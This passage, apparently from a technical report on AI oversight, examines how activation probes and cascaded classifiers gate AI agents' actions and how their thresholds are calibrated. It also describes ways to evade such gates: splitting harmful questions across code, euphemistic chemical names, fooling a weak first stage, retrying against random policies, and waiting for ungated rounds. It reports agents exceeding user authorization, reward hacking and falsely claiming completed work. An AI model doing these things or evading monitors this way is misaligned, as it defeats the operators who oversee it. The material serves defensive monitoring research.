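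The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Both agent tests used one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, and read one of its layers. AgentDojo covered one kind of attack in four simulated workplaces, some with very few cases, and its 38 positive cases were fewer than Gao's minimum of 40. Gao timed the copying of activations but didn't measure the cost of reviewing alarms or blocking work. The attackers didn't adapt to the monitor. The study shows that good probes can make poor alarms, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

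### Too little data, overlapping scores or a changed population

The shortfalls in Gao's tests have different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

ST-WebAgentBench had too little calibration data to set a threshold. It had 23 safe templates, but a 10% false-alarm limit needs 29 and a 5% limit needs 59. The test runs produced 2,237 readings, one before each action, but extra readings from the same templates don't add independent cases. The monitor raised no false alarms only because it couldn't raise any alarm without a threshold. An operator in this position needs more safe tasks, and a better probe wouldn't solve the problem.

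In LASR, the main problem at the 5% limit was that scores overlapped: many requests the model went on to refuse scored below the highest-scoring requests it answered, so no threshold could separate the two groups. Gao checked this by setting the threshold directly at the 5% point, without the extra caution that certification requires, and the activation monitor caught 74.8% of refusals instead of 71.9%. More calibration data would therefore have helped only slightly, and the operator would need a probe that separates the two groups better.

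Models Under Pressure seems to combine both problems. With 69 safe inputs, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest score in the sample. The combined monitor then raised false alarms on 0.7% of inputs, far below the limit. With a larger sample, the threshold could probably have been lower and the monitor would have caught more than 64% of high-stakes inputs.

Gao's calibration and test sets for AgentDojo contained different user tasks. For the 10% limit, the 100 calibration cases gave 95% confidence that the activation monitor's false-alarm rate would be below 8.9%, but the monitor raised an alarm on 14 of the 75 safe test cases. Gao calculates that the chance of at least 14 false alarms would be only 0.17% if both sets came from the same population, so the scores of safe cases evidently differed between them. The operator would need to recalibrate on tasks like those the agent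 now performs, because collecting more of the old tasks wouldn't help.

Kumar and colleagues certified false-alarm limits for a monitor that tracks an agent's behaviour, such as repeated actions and token use, rather than its activations. They randomly divided the successful tasks into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. The false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in 2.0% to 6.5% of these trials, depending on the limit, which is close to the 5% that the method allows. But the certification failed when a stronger model took over the planning, and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled.

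A change in the mix of tasks can have a similar effect even if each kind of task stays the same. At the 5% setting on AgentDojo, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. The Slack rate is very rough because it is based on only two alarms, but a company whose agents began to use Slack more often might exceed its false-alarm limit.

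### AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold

A probe with a high AUROC can still catch little at a strict threshold, as the first section explained, and the share caught can even rise when AUROC falls. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained an activation monitor to rank well only at false-positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). A version trained for the 5% limit failed, catching 57.4% instead of 71.9%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so the experiment is better evidence that choosing by AUROC can select the wrong monitor than that this training method works.

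An AUROC can also be measured on a different unit from the one the gate acts on. The AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo comes from ranking individual attempts, while the detection rate of zero is for cases with up to ten attempts each. One high-scoring safe attempt gives the whole case a high score, and the certified threshold has to be above the scores of nearly all such cases.

Acting on alarms may not be worthwhile even when a monitor detects failures well. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that stop a simulated robot and restart its task when they predict failure. Under its cost model, even a detector that recognized every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before the unnecessary restarts outweighed the savings from stopping early. Real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on conventional measures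 of detection and timing, but acting on their alarms did not beat never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Failures in this study only wasted time, so a gate against serious harm could tolerate more false alarms, as the cost rule in the previous section implies.

### What activations can add to the visible text

Gao also gives a short proof of a point from earlier sections, that activations add no information to the text. Let O be everything the agent's model has read, and let A be the resulting activation. The model computes A from O by a fixed function f, so anyone who knows O and the model could calculate A exactly. If Y is the outcome the monitor predicts, then

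I(Y; A | O) = 0

So once O is known, A provides no further information about Y. Any rule h that uses the activation can also be computed from the text, because h(A) = h(f(O)). The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

The argument assumes that the text monitor sees everything the agent's model saw, including any hidden instructions from the operator, and that the monitor can be arbitrarily complex. A real text classifier might have to reproduce much of the agent's computation to match the probe, so a probe can still do better in practice.

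Gao's results fit this. At the 5% limit, adding activations to the text monitor raised the share caught by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 points on LASR. The LASR gain was 8 points on requests absent from the training data. On AgentDojo, the combined monitor caught one case fewer than the text monitor at the 5% limit and the same cases at the 10% limit.

The strength of the text monitor may explain part of the difference. On Models Under Pressure, it used only simple features of the wording, so it was easy to improve on. On LASR and AgentDojo, it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, which is twice the size of the AgentDojo agent's model and needs far more compute than a probe. At the 10% limit on AgentDojo, activations alone caught 20 of the 38 positive cases and the text monitor caught 22, with a similar number of false alarms.

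## How a cascade sends uncertain cases to a slower reviewer

A cascade can combine a probe's low cost with a slower reviewer's accuracy, but the operator has to decide which cases to send to the reviewer and what to do with its answer.

### The two-threshold rule

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds on the probe's score:

- At or below the lower threshold, the case is cleared and the reviewer never sees it.
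- Between the thresholds, the reviewer decides.
- At or above the upper threshold, the probe raises an alarm without a review.

The cost example from the section on thresholds gives a value for each. Refusing a legitimate task cost $10, missing a harmful one cost $1,000 and a review cost $0.10. The reviewer caught 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly stopped 2% of legitimate ones. If p is the probability that a task is harmful, the average costs are:

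clear: 1,000p

review: 0.10 + 0.20(1 − p) + 100p

refuse: 10(1 − p)

Review becomes cheaper than clearing at about p = 0.03%, as before, and refusal becomes cheaper than review at about p = 8.8%. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the refusal threshold corresponds to a score of 0.999 from an ideal probe, so few tasks would be refused without review. A better reviewer raises this threshold. If the reviewer caught 99% of harmful tasks, refusal would be cheaper than review only above about p = 49%.

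An operator can also leave out the upper threshold. In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, every exchange that scores above a single threshold goes to the second stage, so the probe never blocks an exchange by itself.

### Average cost and delay

Let e be the escalation rate, c the cost of a check and d the time it takes. The averages per action are:

cost = c(probe) + e · c(reviewer)

delay = d(probe) + e · d(reviewer)

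The escalation rate combines the shares of legitimate and harmful cases that fall between the thresholds, m_L and m_H:

e = (1 − π) · m_L + π · m_H

When the base rate π is tiny, e is almost equal to m_L, so nearly all of the review cost comes from legitimate traffic. *StepShield* (2026) illustrates this with a cascade that checks individual agent steps. Its first stage uses fixed text patterns, not a probe, and settles 74.2% of steps without a language model. Raising the rate of rogue behaviour from 1% to 20% only raised the escalation rate from 25.1% to 26.9%. At the paper's price of $0.0003 per model check, the hypothetical company would pay about $1,550 a day to review its 20 million actions with this cascade, compared with $6,000 if the model checked every action.

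Suppose the company has a probe that escalates 5.5% of actions to a reviewer that takes two seconds. The 5.5% comes from Anthropic's screening of chatbot traffic, so it is only a stand-in for a rate per action. The average delay is 0.11 seconds per action, or 2.2 seconds per task. The 1.1 million daily reviews would need about 25 model reviewers running around the clock, compared with 463 if every action were reviewed.

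The average is a poor description of what users experience, because an action waits either two seconds or hardly at all. If escalations are independent, the share of 20-action tasks that pause at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.055)^20 ≈ 68%

At the other extreme, all the escalations could fall in 5.5% of tasks, and each of those tasks would pause 20 times, for a total of 40 seconds. The real distribution is probably between these extremes.

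Human reviewers can't replace the model reviewer at the same escalation rate. If each review took five minutes, the company would need more than 11,000 people working eight-hour days. People could realistically serve only as a third stage, for the few cases the model reviewer can't settle.

### Harm that the probe clears

Let a_H and a_L be the shares of harmful and legitimate cases at or above the upper threshold. Let r be the reviewer's recall on the harmful cases it receives, and f its false-positive rate on the legitimate ones. For the whole cascade:

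recall = a_H + m_H · r

false-positive rate = a_L + m_L · f

The cascade's recall can't exceed a_H + m_H, the probe's recall at the lower threshold, because r can't exceed 1. If the probe clears 10% of harmful actions and sends the rest to a reviewer that catches 95% of them, the cascade's recall is 85.5%. A perfect reviewer would raise it only to 90%.

Anthropic's auto mode shows this limit on single agent actions, although its first stage is a language model and not a probe. The model first outputs a single token, "block" or "allow". If it outputs "block", the same model runs again with step-by-step reasoning before the final decision. Anthropic measured false alarms on the real tool calls described earlier and misses on two sets of harmful actions: 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

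| | Legitimate actions flagged | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the legitimate actions it received, but it also cleared about 11% of the real overreach that the first stage had caught. Even a flawless second stage would have missed 6.6% of the overreach, because the first stage had already let it through. Anthropic expected this tradeoff and instructed the first stage to err on the side of blocking.

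A cascade still needs a reviewer with a very low false-positive rate. The company's limit is one wrongful stop in 40,000 legitimate actions. If 5.5% of those actions reach the reviewer, it can wrongly stop only one in every 2,200 it receives. Auto mode's second stage wrongly stopped about one in 21. At that rate, the company would interrupt about 5% of its legitimate tasks if false alarms were independent.

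The limit on recall is more serious when someone is trying to evade the gate. In their 2025 study of prompts about biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker can bypass the stronger stage by getting the weak first stage to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence. Tests on a fixed set of old attacks can't measure this risk, because the attackers weren't trying to evade that first stage.

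### Why the stages should make different mistakes

A reviewer helps only if it can tell harmful cases from legitimate ones among those the probe has flagged. *Agentic Security* (2026) illustrates this with likelihood ratios for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. The first stage flags 90% of real vulnerabilities and 30% of false leads, for a likelihood ratio of 3. The second flags 85% and 10%, for a ratio of 8.5. If the two stages' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 25.5. With a base rate of 5%, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 14% with the first stage alone to 57% with both.

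If the second stage instead repeats the first stage's mistakes, its likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and it adds only delay. *Agentic Security* concludes that two prompts to the same model amount to a single detector. Auto mode is evidence against so strong a claim, because its second stage had a likelihood ratio of about 19 for real overreach even though both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt. Letting the model reason seems to have made the second stage different enough from the first to be useful.

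A cascade can outperform its second stage alone when the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that some cascades were slightly better than the expensive second stage by itself, even though these cascades did not combine the two stages' scores. They attribute this to the first stage clearing many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, but few harmful ones that it would have caught. They caution that this advantage may disappear against attackers who learn to avoid the first stage.

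Sending more cases to another reviewer doesn't always improve accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested three-stage cascades in which each model passed the cases it was least sure about to the next. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of cases. For another type, every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy. The later models in these cascades were less accurate overall than the first.

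### Reviewing the cases near the median

To detect high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues built one of the first cascades that used an activation probe. They sent the k% of conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the uncertain cases. They averaged the two scores for those conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest. Reviewing the conversations with the highest or lowest scores worked less consistently, as did replacing the average with the larger score or the language model's score alone.

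With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the reviewer, sending it 40% of conversations gave about the same mean AUROC as sending it all of them. More generally, a cascade often matched its reviewer at a third to half of the cost. A fine-tuned Gemma reviewer with one billion parameters improved the results even though it performed worse alone than the probe did. The same model made the results much worse when it was only prompted. The probe did not improve the accuracy of the strongest reviewer, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, but the cascade came close to that reviewer's accuracy at a fraction of the cost.

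This rule for choosing cases would fail in a real gate. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test data so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, which puts the hardest cases near the median. In the running example, at most one action in 10,000 is harmful, so an action with a median score is almost certainly legitimate. The reviewer would read ordinary actions while the most suspicious ones went unread. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the rule in deployment.

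### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with prompted Gemini models to detect cyber misuse in prompts. Their simplest rule, a symmetric band, sends a prompt to the Gemini reviewer when its logit is within δ of the probe's usual threshold t, so a larger δ means more reviews. The operator only has to choose δ, but there is no reason to expect the best lower and upper thresholds to be equally far from t, especially when false alarms and missed attacks aren't equally harmful.

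They therefore searched over pairs of thresholds. Each pair gives one point on a graph of weighted error against review cost. An operator whose budget falls between two points can switch between the two policies at random. For example, if one policy reviews 2% of prompts with an error of 2.6% and another reviews 10% with an error of 2.2%, flipping a fair coin for each prompt gives an average of 6% reviewed and an error of 2.4%. The best available trade-off is therefore the lower convex hull of the points, the shape of a string pulled tight beneath them.

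Trying every pair would be slow, since N prompts allow roughly N²/2 of them. The method in the paper's Appendix E starts with the reviewer deciding everything and then removes reviews from both ends:

1. Sort the prompts by the probe's logit.
2. For each k, calculate L(k), the change in error if the probe clears the k lowest-scoring prompts without a review.
3. Calculate R(k), the change in error if the probe flags the k highest-scoring prompts without a review.
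4. Take the lower convex hull of each curve. Then remove reviews from whichever end adds the least error per review saved, until none are left.

This works because the two ends don't affect each other, so the total change is L + R. After sorting, the remaining work is linear in N. The changes can be negative, since the probe is sometimes right where the reviewer is wrong. Removing those reviews both saves money and reduces error.

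The policy with the lowest error is always a corner of the hull, so it uses a single pair of thresholds and no random choice. This makes it more secure. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit a random policy by resending a request until the random choice favoured the attacker. An agent that retries a blocked action could unintentionally have the same effect.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest error when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. That error was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone, and sending more prompts to Flash raised it. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that had a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This must be a different setting, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all, if every prompt cost the same. The 8% figure is uncertain because Appendix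 E gives about 3% for the same lowest-error point.

Flash was a better reviewer than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

None of these rankings is secure. The error bars are 95% confidence intervals, and most of the settings overlap. For the probe, they show how much the result might change with another 100 training runs. For Flash, they reflect only the limited size of the test set. To combine the two, Kramár and colleagues approximated the cascade's error as

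(1 − e) · probe error + e · Flash error

The cascade's measured error was lower than both the probe's and the reviewer's, which would be impossible if it were a weighted average of the two. The error bars are rough because their formula treats the reviewed prompts as a random sample, while the cascade selects prompts the probe is uncertain about. The researchers also plotted the threshold sweep on test data, which may make the best setting look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

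### Four Anthropic systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that screen chatbot exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The overhead figures are relative to the first system, not to the model being guarded.

| System | Relative overhead | Sent to second stage | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production refusals |
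|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | no second stage | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | no second stage | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | about 10% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The first system checked prompts and replies separately, which attackers could exploit in two ways. They could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to assemble them, so the prompt looked harmless. They could also have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless. The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. It cost 50% more because a larger model had to read the replies.

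The third system put a text classifier in front of the main one, which was about three times larger. By the cost formula, the first stage uses about 33% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything, and reviewing 10% of traffic uses another 10%. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report, so reducing escalations further would have saved little. The overhead was 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier's, but a factor of three came from an updated main classifier and only a factor of roughly two from the cascade.

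Replacing the first stage with a linear probe cut the added computation by another factor of eight, to about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

### How the probe and the classifier share the decision

In the production system, the reviewer doesn't simply overrule the probe. For escalated exchanges, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 produces its own logit, and the system combines the two:

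z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is −0.15, which is close to undecided. The classifier alone would have confidently cleared the exchange.

Averaging helps because the two classifiers make different errors, as an earlier section reported. Cunningham and colleagues trained both on the same kind of data, so the errors probably differ because one classifier reads activations and the other reads text. When they tested averaging on stored attacks, they chose the weights on the test set, which could have inflated the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

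On stored red-team exchanges, this kind of cascade stopped more attacks than the text classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the computation. The saving was smaller in production, where the cascade escalated 5.5% of traffic and so used about one-eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on everything.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. But McKenzie and colleagues note that targeted attacks on linear probes can succeed, though these often require access to the model's internals. The red-team campaign tested the complete system, so its results don't show which stage is easier to beat.

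### What the red-teamers found

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight questions in that much detail.

That is one vulnerability per 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems, but the counts are too small to rank the last three. At the rate found for the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising. Even the oldest system's rate would produce only 3.7. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with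 their marking criteria.

A bounty programme may also miss attacks that more determined people can find. In the programme that tested the cascade of text classifiers, participants found no attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme found such attacks with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Which refusal rate to compare with 0.05%

The production system's flag rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, which scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without acting on the results. Anthropic's summary calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the traffic was unlabelled, so some of the flagged queries may have been harmful.

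Cunningham and colleagues compare the refusal rate of the cascade with a probe, about 0.05%, with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's summary describes this as an 87% drop. But their own implementation of the original classifiers refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, so the refusal rate was higher with the probe than without it. The mix of users may also have changed between the measurements. The probe's clear benefit in these figures is that it saves computation.

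If 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage and the system flagged 0.05%, fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. This suggests the second stage was much more selective than auto mode's. But if nearly all of those flags were false alarms, the false-positive rate would still be about 20 times the hypothetical company's limit.

### Tuning a cascade step by step

1. **Measure the reviewer.** Time it on real transcripts at the busiest hour, when reviews may have to queue. Decide which actions can run while a review is pending.
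2. **Collect whole tasks.** Gather legitimate and harmful tasks like those the agent will face, including hard negatives and long tasks in which the harm comes late. Divide them into a tuning set and a test set, and keep every action from a task in the same set.
3. **Set the lower threshold from the harmful tasks.** If the system must catch 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer should catch 95% of those it receives, the probe has to pass on at least 94.7%. For their cascade of text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues likewise set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of internal red-team examples.
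4. **Check the cost on legitimate tasks.** Measure the escalation rate and count how many tasks pause, since the formula for independent actions may be wrong. If there are too many reviews, look for a better probe or a cheaper reviewer first. Raising the threshold lowers the limit on recall.
5. **Test the reviewer on escalated cases only.** These are harder than average, so its accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide.
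6. **Choose how to combine the scores.** Compare the reviewer's score alone with a weighted average, using the tuning set. Equal weights are a reasonable place to start.
7. **Decide whether to add an upper threshold.** It saves a review only when the probe is nearly certain, and every false alarm above it stops legitimate work directly.
8. **Set the final threshold on complete legitimate tasks.** Run fresh tasks through both stages and record each task's highest final score, counting actions that the probe clears as the lowest possible score. By the sample-size rule from the previous section, a limit of 0.05% of tasks needs about 6,000 independent ones.
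9. **Test the finished system.** Run it once on the test set, then give it to attackers who know how both stages work. Ask them specifically for harmful tasks that never trigger the probe.
10. **Run it in shadow mode, and audit what it clears.** Random audits find rare harm slowly. If the company reviewed 0.1% of cleared actions, it would check about 19,000 a day. If the probe were clearing 10 harmful actions a day, the audit would come across one about every 100 days. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold will find near misses sooner, but some of the sample should stay random because a successful attack on the probe may score very low.
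11. **Repeat steps 3 to 10 after any change** to the agent's model, the serving software, the reviewer or the mix of tasks.

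## What has been measured on agents themselves

The production figures for activation probes come from prompts and chatbot exchanges. Tests on agents are much smaller, and in many of them the probe predicts something other than harm, such as a badly formed tool call or a failed task. The results suggest that a probe can get useful information from a single step, but usually raises too many false alarms to be used on its own to stop the agent.

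### Why results on prompts may not carry over

A classifier can judge many prompts by their content. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous whoever asks for them. But whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user has authorized. In its engineering post on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. The same command would have been fine if the user had clearly asked for it.

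A monitor that reacts to dangerous-looking commands will raise false alarms. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes that AGrail, a text-based monitor, made on a command-line agent. AGrail flagged the agent for reading error logs, counting files and deleting files that the user had told it to delete.

An agent's context includes tool results, such as web pages and files that strangers may have written. A separate text classifier doesn't have to be given these. Auto mode's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, partly because Anthropic found that adding tool results and the agent's own explanations made it worse at judging unauthorized actions. A probe on the agent's own model can't exclude tool results, because the model's activations reflect everything in the agent's context. This could help the probe detect when planted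 instructions have misled the agent, but only if it has learned to recognize such cases. Luo and colleagues trained their probe mainly on tasks in which the user asked for something harmful, and it did not reliably detect malicious instructions in tool output.

The same score can also mean different things in different situations. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) uses an activation score for reward hacking, in which a model games its measure of success instead of doing the task. It combines this score with features of the agent's situation to estimate the risk of the next action, rather than treating the score itself as the probability of a bad action. A threshold set on isolated replies may therefore be wrong for actions.

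An action gate also makes a decision at every step, so its false alarms accumulate, and a harmful action it misses may do permanent damage.

### Probes that score tool calls and steps

Yeats and colleagues ran 18 open models on 750 tool-use problems each. Leaving out models that made too many mistakes, they trained linear probes to detect wrong tool calls from the activation at the end of each call. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct calls by models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% of those by models with about 8 billion.

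A gate that refused a third of correct calls would be useless, and one that sent them to a reviewer would save little reviewing. Each probe was trained on about 525 calls, fewer than 90 of them wrong, so more data might improve the results. But a call can be harmful without being wrong, as when a perfectly formed delete command does great damage. More encouragingly, probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many of the models. A safety probe would need this ability, because its developer can't anticipate every kind of harm.

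Luo and colleagues, who first released their system as AgentLens, trained probes to detect harm directly. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 194 command-line tasks, about half of them malicious. Before each action, a linear probe read the activation at the last token of the context. A step counted as harmful only if it directly carried out part of an attack.

They report accuracy and F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Together with the number of steps in each test set, these scores imply the following error rates per step:

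| Agent's model | Harmless steps flagged | Harmful steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 3 of 228 (0.4% to 1.3%) | 1 to 3 of 241 (0.4% to 1.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 158 (3.2%) | 1 of 78 (1.3%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 72 (4.2%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

If false alarms were independent, a legitimate task with 20 actions would have between an 8% and a 57% chance of at least one.

The test was probably easier than real gating. Apart from refusals, all the harmless steps came from harmless tasks, and Luo and colleagues left out the preparatory steps of malicious tasks. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing a malicious task without judging the action itself, although some of the harmless steps deliberately imitated attacks. The researchers also seem to have chosen which layer to read by its accuracy on the test tasks.

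When the system flags a step, it changes 10 of the numbers in one layer's activations to steer the agent away from harm, rather than blocking the step. A language model tries about eight strengths of this change before settling on one. With the system on, the agents completed an average of 93.4% of the harmless tasks they had completed without it. An operator would probably care more about the lost tasks than about the error rate per step.

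*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes the agent's transcript through a second, open model and reads that model's activations instead of the agent's. A small network combines the readings from each step into a running risk score. This would work for agents built on closed models, but it loses the main advantage of probing the agent directly, which is that the agent has already done most of the computation.

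On ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe agent trajectories, the version that used Llama 3.1 8B caught 91.9% of unsafe trajectories by the end, but only 41.4% before the agent had finished. Its accuracy, F1 score and recall imply that, using only the final score, it also flagged about 21% of safe trajectories. A gate that acted on the running score at the same threshold would flag at least as many, because any step could trigger it.

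Such error rates may be tolerable if the response to an alarm is milder. *MCAIR* (2026) uses a probe during a task to detect when an agent is likely to claim that it has done work it hasn't. When the risk is high, the system makes the agent check its claims. A false alarm leads to extra checking, and the task can continue.

### Stopping episodes that are likely to fail

None of these monitors limits false alarms over a whole task. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does, but its purpose is to save computation by stopping agents that would fail anyway.

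The experiments used three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent must make an item by following recipes with several steps. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a request. Each combination of model and environment had 800 episodes, or attempts at a task. A gate at each of the first six rounds used a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the episode would fail.

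The operator chooses what share of successful episodes must pass every gate. Ruan and colleagues call this share recall, but it is one minus the false-positive rate per task and doesn't measure how many failures the gates catch. Controlling each gate separately isn't enough, because the share that passes every gate depends on whether the gates stop the same episodes.

The method therefore sets the six thresholds together:

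1. Divide the tasks into 20% for setting thresholds, 20% for choosing among combinations of thresholds and 60% for testing.
2. For each gate, consider six minimum pass rates between 85% and 100%. For each rate, find the lowest threshold that meets it with 95% confidence.
3. Try all 46,656 combinations on the second set of tasks. Keep those in which the share of successful episodes passing every gate is at least two percentage points above the target.
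4. Use the combination that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, stop no episodes.

The table gives the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random divisions of the tasks. "Single gate" is the best policy that uses only one of the six rounds.

| Environment and model | Single gate, 90% target | Six gates, 90% target | Single gate, 95% target | Six gates, 95% target | Six gates, 97% target |
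|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |

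Six gates help because failure becomes predictable at different times. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the probe's AUROC was already 0.86 in the first round. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, it rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

The average share of successful episodes that passed was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every configuration. Results varied more between individual divisions of the tasks, and a real operator would have only one division. In a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the share fell below the target in up to 4 of 20 divisions, depending on the target, or up to 12 without the two-point margin. The savings are also uncertain, since in another batch of 20 divisions for the same model and environment, the 97% target saved only 15.5% of tokens, about half the figure in the table.

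Ruan and colleagues also tested ALFWorld, a harder environment of simulated household tasks. For Qwen-2.5-7B, targets of 90%, 92%, 95% and 97% produced averages of 89.1%, 90.0%, 94.3% and 96.9%, all slightly below target. The gates saved 10.7% of tokens at the 95% target. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, which left few successful episodes for setting thresholds. Its gates stopped very little and saved 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target.

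The activations were more useful than simple signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour, such as error messages and low confidence in its own words. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, a monitor that used only these signs saved 9.9% of tokens at the 95% target, while the probe saved 41.6%. Adding the signs to the probe brought no further gain. Ruan and colleagues did not compare the probe with a language model that read the transcript. They also obtained the activations by replaying recorded episodes, so they did not measure delay.

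### What a safety gate could borrow

The probes in this experiment predict task failure, not harm. An agent that efficiently copies a customer database for an attacker has succeeded at its task, so the probe probably wouldn't stop it. The calibration method could still be useful.

An operator could set one limit on false alarms for a whole task and use data to divide it among the gates. Dividing it equally worked badly for Ruan and colleagues, saving 3% to 8% of tokens in TextCraft at the 90% target and none in WebShop. A safety gate might divide the limit by type of action instead of by round, and allow most of the false alarms on actions that are hard to undo.

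The operator could also test the chosen thresholds once on fresh tasks, because a search through thousands of combinations can find one that looks good by luck. Ruan and colleagues describe this test as an optional last step. The number of successful tasks it needs follows the same sample-size rule as before. Their 90% target allows a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is 200 times the hypothetical company's limit of 0.05%.

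Some parts of the method would be dangerous in a safety gate. When there is too little data, it stops nothing, which is sensible for saving computation but would let every attack through a safety gate. The operator would need another fallback, such as sending all irreversible actions to a reviewer. The method also has no gates after round six and may switch off some of the earlier ones, so an attacker who discovered this could wait for a round without a gate.

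### Auto mode, a gate that reads text

Claude Code's auto mode gates individual actions in production, and its published error rates are a useful comparison even though its classifier reads text rather than activations. Fixed rules allow most actions without running the classifier. These include read-only and search tools, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

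In the previous section's figures, the two stages together flagged 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of real overreach. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a "force-push", which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

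An independent test suggests that authorization is a serious weakness. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but not the permitted scope or level of risk. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 harmful ones (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (20%).

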